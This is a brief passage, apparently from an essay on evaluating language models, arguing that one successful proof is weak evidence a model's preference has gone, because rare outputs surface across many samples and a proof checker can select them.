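The proof is much weaker evidence that the preference has gone. Each step of a new argument can be fairly probable given the steps before it. A successful proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed. If a model writes a particular construction once in a million attempts, it has a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once in three million, and a proof checker can then pick it out. Someone who asked the model only once would almost certainly get something more typical.
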